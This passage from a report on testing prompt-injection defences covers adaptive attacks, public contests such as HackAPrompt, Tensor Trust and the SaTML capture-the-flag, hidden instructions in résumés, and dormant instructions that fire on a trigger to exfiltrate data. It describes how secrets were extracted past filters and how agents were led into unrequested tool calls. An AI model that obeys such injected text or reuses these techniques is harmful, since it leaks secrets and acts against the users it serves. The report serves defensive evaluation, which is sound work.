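| Falcon3 7B | 94.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7% | 99.0% | 100% | 73.6% |

DefensiveTokens roughly halved the average attack success rate, from 95.2% to 48.8%, while ordinary wording made no useful difference. This is the best result in these studies for a defence of this kind under an adaptive attack, but a defence that fails about half the time is still broken. On Qwen2.5, hand-written attacks with the same target succeeded only 1% of the time, so a static test would have made the defence look much more effective.

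The true rates may also be higher, because Chen, Wang and colleagues did not try attacks that revise whole messages. Nasr and colleagues recommend such attacks and consider gradient attacks unreliable. The method also assumes an honest user and malicious data. Chen, Wang and colleagues state that it does not apply when the user is the attacker, so it was not meant to protect the shop's discount code from a customer.

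### Current frontier models

By the autumn of 2026, the best models resisted nearly all older attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that static benchmarks stopped distinguishing between frontier models in mid-2025. It also cites Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which attacks from a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The contest's participants had adapted those attacks to other models, so the attacks were a static test of the newer ones.

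Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker from eight teams of two agents, each with its own strategy. The agents can see the best attempts so far and leave notes for their teammates, and each may test 20 messages, or 320 in all. They attacked 100 made-up scenarios where the goal was a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about tutoring. Using a harmless goal tests whether the model sticks to the user's task without relying on training to refuse dangerous actions. The score gives partial credit for calling the right tool with the wrong details, so the agents can tell when they are getting closer.

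With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the results were:

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to attack than the others. But the attacker broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts and 21 more in the next 170, with no sign of slowing. The attacker's successful messages often presented the irrelevant tool call as a source of data that the user's task needed, much like the false prerequisites that worked on models a year earlier.

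Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model and did not test any template defence, so the table doesn't show whether Spotlighting would help Gemini 4 Argon. The table does suggest that a developer who needs resistance to injection should choose the model first. Templates made little difference in most of Nasr and colleagues' tests, whereas the models in the table range from resisting almost none of the scenarios to resisting two thirds of them.

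A smaller test used a weaker attacker on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences switched on. The attacker broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%) within 25 queries, far below the 99% for the same model in the table. The goals, attacker and budget also differed, so the outside defences may explain only part of the gap.

### What one attack can prove

A successful attack can be strong evidence against a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the shop claims that no message has more than a one-in-a-million chance of leaking the code, and an attacker gets the code within 5,000 messages. If the claim were true, the chance of any leak in 5,000 messages would be at most 0.5%.

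One leak may not disprove a weaker claim. If the shop allows a leak probability of 0.1% per message, occasional leaks are expected in 5,000 messages. The tester should then resend the message that caused the leak. If it leaks the code in 30 out of 30 fresh replies, its leak probability is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. That is far above 0.1%, so the shop's claim is false.

If the shop then adds a rule against the message that succeeded, the template has changed and the old attack no longer proves anything about it. The shop would have to repeat the whole search, because an attacker would also start from the new wording. A single successful attack also doesn't show how common such messages are or how long another attacker would need to find one.

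A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with a particular budget and a particular score to guide it, did not find a message that works. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". In Deep and colleagues' tests of sandwiching, the results looked reassuring for 276 rounds.

The results of an attack on a defended system need to be compared with those of the same attack on an undefended one. The static attack on GPT-5 Mini failed in every scenario both with and without Spotlighting, so the test could not show whether Spotlighting helped. The search attack broke the unprotected GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios and succeeded less often against Spotlighting, which is at least some evidence that the defence helped. Testers should therefore always run the attack on the undefended template as well, and report the attacking model, the number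 of attempts and the feedback that model received.

Even a strong attacker model is soon too weak to test newer models well. Kurakin and colleagues used three earlier Gemini models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, and none of them broke any scenario in 150 attempts. Tests with only those three attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect record. The fourth attacker, Gemini 4 Argon itself, broke 13 scenarios in the same number of attempts.

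## Competitions and attacks on deployed products

People still find attacks that programs miss, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' competition. In other public contests, thousands more people have attacked prompts meant to enforce a rule or protect a secret.

### HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people competed for $37,500 in prizes. The organisers wrote ten prompt templates for tasks such as translation. Attackers had to make the model print a set phrase or a secret key that the template contained. They could read each template in full and choose which of three models to attack, though some challenges blocked certain words in the input.

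The competition's organisers had followed the best practice of the time and believed their templates were robust. Participants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emoji and may have no solution.

In the practice area, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded. In official entries, 83.2% of 41,596 prompts succeeded, presumably because people mostly entered attacks that had already worked for them. The templates and models were the same in both, so neither percentage is a good measure of how strong the templates were.

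In *Tensor Trust*, an online game from the same year, players wrote the defences as well (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). Each player guarded a simulated bank account with an opening instruction, a closing instruction and an access code. The attacker's text went between the two instructions, as in sandwiching. The model had to reply "access granted" to the code and to nothing else, and the game rejected any defence that failed to accept its own code, so players couldn't win by refusing everything. Attackers didn't see the defence. They could trick the model into granting access directly, or get it to reveal the code and then type it in.

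Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed the game's full log from June 2023 to February 2024, in which 3,244 players made 415,644 attacks on 4,415 accounts. Of these attacks, 7.9% succeeded. Attackers hijacked at least 3,316 of the accounts, or 75%. The true number is probably higher, because the count of hijacks starts five weeks after the log does. But many owners had more or less abandoned their accounts, and owners came back within a week after only 27% of the breaches.

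The log also shows that rewriting a prompt after an attack helps. Players could read every attack on their account in full, and those who changed their defence nearly always rewrote the instructions. Near-copies of the successful attack worked 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards. For exact copies, the rate fell from 86% to 36%. The before and after figures come from partly different accounts, but a stricter comparison with other accounts over the same periods also found a drop of about 24 percentage points.

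Rewriting a prompt therefore helps against a known attack, but an exact copy of the attack still worked more than a third of the time, even though the prompt's owner could have tested against it. Fewer than half of the owners who came back ran such a test within a week, so carelessness may explain some of these failures.

Players also reused attacks that had worked against them. When an attack broke a player's defence, that player used it on somebody else within a week in 10% of cases. The rate was 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating but that the player had not received. Texts that the attacker had first received as a victim made up 9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis and 23% of the successful hijacks.

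Toyer and colleagues tested three promising attacks from the game on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. They adapted each attack to get a joke that the chatbots normally refused to tell, and tried it with ten phrasings of the request. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text.

### A secret behind a prompt and two filters

The contest closest to the shop's problem took place in 2024 at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, report that 163 teams registered. In the first phase, teams protected a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. They could write instructions for the model, a Python filter and a filter that used an LLM. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 defences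 after checking that the model still gave useful answers to ordinary questions.

In the second phase, teams attacked each other's defences. They could practise freely against random secrets, then had a limited number of scored attempts at a fixed secret. To score, a team had to submit the secret itself. Deep and colleagues' test of an output filter lacked this check, so it could not detect a disguised leak.

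Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. Many filters deleted the secret from the reply or changed its capitalisation. Attackers got around them by asking for each character on its own line, with a note on whether it was a digit, a capital or a small letter. Other attackers asked for help writing a script to protect the secret, and the script often contained it. The three winning defences all put decoy secrets in the prompt, but attackers collected the decoys and told the model to ignore them.

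A single success rate would give a poor picture of this contest:

- Of 137,063 chats, 4% extracted the secret.
- Of the 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, 51% ended with the team getting the secret at least once.
- Of the 44 defences, 100% lost their secret to at least one team.

The 4% includes many failed experiments by teams that later succeeded. The 100% depends on how many teams took part. If each of 65 teams had an independent 5% chance of breaking a defence, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them would break it. The 51% is the most useful figure for a company that wants to know what one determined attacker could do, although teams chose which defences to attack and may have preferred weak ones.

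About 15% of the successful chats contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of the unsuccessful ones. Some attackers opened with harmless questions because the model was then more likely to comply. A test that sends one message per chat would miss these attacks.

### Agents with rules to follow

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a much larger contest, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The contest had 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the system prompt told a medical assistant never to disclose one patient's records to another, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and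 human experts handled appeals.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. At least one attack succeeded against every model in every scenario. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude models, but robustness was only weakly related to a model's general ability. GPT-4.5, for instance, was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

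The success rate was 12.7% when measured per session instead of per attempt. It was 5.7% when the attacker messaged the agent directly and 27.1% when the attacker hid instructions in outside data. The two kinds of attack used different scenarios, so the difference between the rates doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the instructions.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20–60% of the scenarios. With ten, most models did so in nearly all of them. The rise is so steep partly because every attack had already worked in the contest, and models from the contest were tested with some that had worked on them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part, and this is better evidence that attacks carry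 over to new models. The replay measures how quickly someone with a list of proven attacks can succeed, but finding those attacks took far more attempts.

These models are now old. The best recent models resist nearly all attacks reused from public contests, but some of Kurakin and colleagues' adaptive attacks still succeed against them.

### Counting attackers instead of attempts

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a measure that avoids some of the trouble with attempts. They work at the security company Lakera, whose online game Gandalf asks players to get a password out of an LLM, and they released 279,000 attacks from it. Their unit is the session, a series of messages in which the attacker can learn from each reply. Let $B = 1$ if the defence blocks every attack in a session, and $B = 0$ if one gets through. The attacker failure rate of a defence $D$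 is

$$\mathrm{AFR}(D) = \Pr(B = 1)$$

If each pairing of a team and a defence at SaTML counts as one session, attackers failed in 49% of sessions and 96% of chats. The two rates would be equal if each session had only one message.

The measure still depends on who the attackers are and when they give up, so a defence looks stronger if its attackers stop after three messages.

Pfister and colleagues also measure how much a defence worsens the product for ordinary users, which the contest figures leave out. Their main measure is the share of user sessions that the defence never blocks. This can be misleading for a defence in the system prompt, because the prompt may make replies worse without causing a refusal, for example by making a support assistant curt. They therefore also compare the length of the replies with and without the defence.

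The table compares the four contests whose rules and results appear above.

| Contest | Attackers | Attempts | Success per attempt | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt (practice area) | over 2,800 | 560,161 prompts | 7.7% | 9 of 10 challenges |
| Tensor Trust | 3,244 | 415,644 attacks | 7.9% | at least 75% of accounts |
| SaTML 2024 | 65 teams | 137,063 chats | 4.0% | all 44 defences |
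| Agent contest, 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | 3.4% | every scenario on all 22 models |

The tasks, rules and models all changed, so the falling success rates don't show progress. How people took part also affects the figures. Contests attract volunteers who enjoy this kind of problem, can win money and risk nothing by failing, so they probably do better than a typical dishonest customer. A criminal with more to gain might put in more effort. In Tensor Trust, the leading players targeted weakly defended accounts until the designers restricted this. OpenAI's o3 was added to the agent contest after participants had already had weeks of practice, which may have raised the success rate of attacks on it.

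### Early chatbots and résumés

Attackers have also extracted prompts from products in use. Toyer and colleagues recount that an attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 revealed its secret codename, "Sydney". The codename is the closest real counterpart to the shop's discount code. When Toyer and colleagues looked for other products to test with attacks from their game, they found that the system prompts were usually so easy to overcome that sophisticated attacks were unnecessary.

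The recruitment site Indeed found attacks by job applicants rather than researchers or hobbyists. At a workshop in September 2025, Indeed employees Akdemir and Levy reported hidden instructions in real résumés. Their paper, *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, reproduces examples that tell any AI reading the résumé to rate the candidate highly. In every case they identified, the applicant had used tiny white text that a human recruiter wouldn't notice. Many used stock phrases that circulate online. The study doesn't give the share of résumés with such text or show that it helped anyone get a job.

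Akdemir and Levy then tested whether the wording of the prompt could stop such attacks. They combined ten attack texts with five OpenAI models and 24 versions of the prompt and output format, for a total of 1,200 tests. In each test, the model checked 50 résumés against the employer's criteria. The attack counted as successful if it significantly reduced the number of "no evidence" ratings.

Without any warning in the prompt, attacks succeeded in 30–54% of tests, depending on the format. The best version of the prompt put the résumé between tags, with warnings before and after it that the candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. Attacks succeeded against this version in 4% of tests, and every success was on GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model. On GPT-4.1 mini, all ten attacks succeeded against the worst version and none against the best.

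This is good evidence that a template defence can stop simple, familiar attacks. But the ten texts were a static test set, and choosing the best of 24 versions on those same texts makes the winner look better than it would on new ones. The test could also miss small effects. With 485 ratings per test, a fall in "no evidence" ratings from 34% to 30% would not have been statistically significant, although it could matter to the affected applicants. Akdemir and Levy leave the effect of the warnings on the quality of honest evaluations to future work.

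### Instructions that wait

A test can also miss a whole class of attack because all its examples share one feature. In most tests of indirect injection, the hidden instruction is meant to take effect as soon as the agent reads it. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied instructions that take effect only after a later event, such as the user saying "thanks".

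The researchers tested this attack in August 2026 on nine products, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. In each trial, they put an instruction in a file in a code repository. The user asked the agent to read the files, then sent a harmless second message that contained the trigger. For eight of the products, the attack counted as successful if planted data reached a server the researchers controlled. For the ninth, Google Assistant, the goals included operating household devices and deleting calendar entries.

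The dormant instructions succeeded in 43–83% of trials, depending on the product. Plain commands with the same goals succeeded in at most 3%, even though the agent also got the second message in those trials. Each product had only 30 trials of each kind, so a result of 43%, for instance, is compatible with a true rate between 27% and 61%. Most of the products ran small or fast models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may be lower on the strongest models.

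A larger experiment tested seven models with 896 matched pairs of attacks. The attacks in each pair were identical except that one was a plain command and the other took effect only after a trigger. Most of these models were older than those in the products, and the system prompt contained no template defence. The last column shows what a tester who stopped after the agent's first turn would have found.

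| Model | Plain command | Dormant instruction | Dormant, first turn only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Suppose a tester had tried only the plain commands on Grok 4.20. None of the 896 succeeded, so if they were a random sample of such attacks, the tester could certify with 95% confidence that at most 0.33% of plain commands succeed. The certificate would be correct, but rephrasing the commands would raise the success rate a hundredfold. Testing thousands more plain commands would tighten the bound without revealing this problem. Adding dormant commands would do the same if the test ended before the trigger.

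The same gap affected defences that developers had built from examples of plain commands. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained against injections, followed none of the plain commands but 11.8% of the dormant instructions. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that by the time the trigger arrives, the model treats the instruction as part of the conversation rather than as outside data. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a filter that screens documents, reduced the success rate of dormant instructions on a Llama agent from 34.3% to 22.7%. After retraining on dormant instructions, the success rate was 7.5%.

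The filter was retrained on output from the same generator that produced the test attacks, and nobody tested it against an attacker who rewords the condition. It may therefore be just as weak against the next unfamiliar type of attack. Szczepaniak and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one style of plain command in the product trials, and that a stronger one could narrow the gap.

### Why few incidents reach the record

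In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its ranking of risks to LLM applications, which reflects the views of security practitioners and again puts prompt injection first. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had been based only on the number of recorded incidents.

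OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clear cases reach a public database. This is plausible, but a low count fits other explanations equally well. The number of reports is roughly

$$\text{reports} = \text{systems} \times \text{attempts per system} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{share reported}$$

The table gives three invented cases, each with 10,000 systems and 10 reports a year.

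| Explanation | Attempts per system | Success rate | Share reported | Actual incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low attacker interest | 0.02 | 50% | 10% | 100 |
| Working safeguards | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Under-reporting | 10 | 50% | 0.02% | 50,000 |

Companies could tell these cases apart with data that they mostly already hold. They could estimate the number of attempts by searching a random sample of their logs, or by setting up decoy assistants that guard worthless secrets and counting the attacks. They could then test whether the safeguards are why few attempts succeed by replaying the recorded attempts on a private copy with the safeguards switched off. A jump in the success rate from 0.1% to 50% would mean that the safeguards are working, while little change would mean that the attempts were weak.

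Under-reporting is harder to measure, because a victim may not know about a successful attack. The shop can easily check for leaks, though, by counting how often customers use MAPLE-7731 on orders that no manager approved. This would reveal a leak even if the output disguised the code, as long as somebody uses it. A company without such a code could plant a unique fake password in its prompt and raise an alarm whenever anyone tries it.

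Some of the shortfall may also come from how people classify incidents. An injection that exposes customer data could be recorded as a disclosure of sensitive information, a risk that OWASP ranks second and for which the practitioners' ranking closely matches the incident record. A database that recorded the cause and the damage separately would show whether this is happening.

The résumés provide a little evidence on the first two explanations. They show that ordinary people are interested enough to attempt injections when they have something to gain. But many of them copied well-known phrases, and a good prompt stopped similar attacks on most of the models in Akdemir and Levy's tests. Template defences might therefore prevent many real incidents even though contestants broke every one at SaTML, because most real attackers may never try as hard.

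The past record may also be a poor guide to the next few years. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at the security company Pillar Security, says most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them. An injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions, which gives attackers more reason to try.

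Incident databases also have selection effects, because they contain only attacks that somebody noticed, traced to an injection and chose to disclose. Well-known products attract more scrutiny, and researchers publish their demonstrations, while a company that quietly fixes a leak has little reason to announce it. Dormant instructions are especially likely to escape notice, because the harmful action can come several messages after the agent read the document containing them, when the user has stopped watching.
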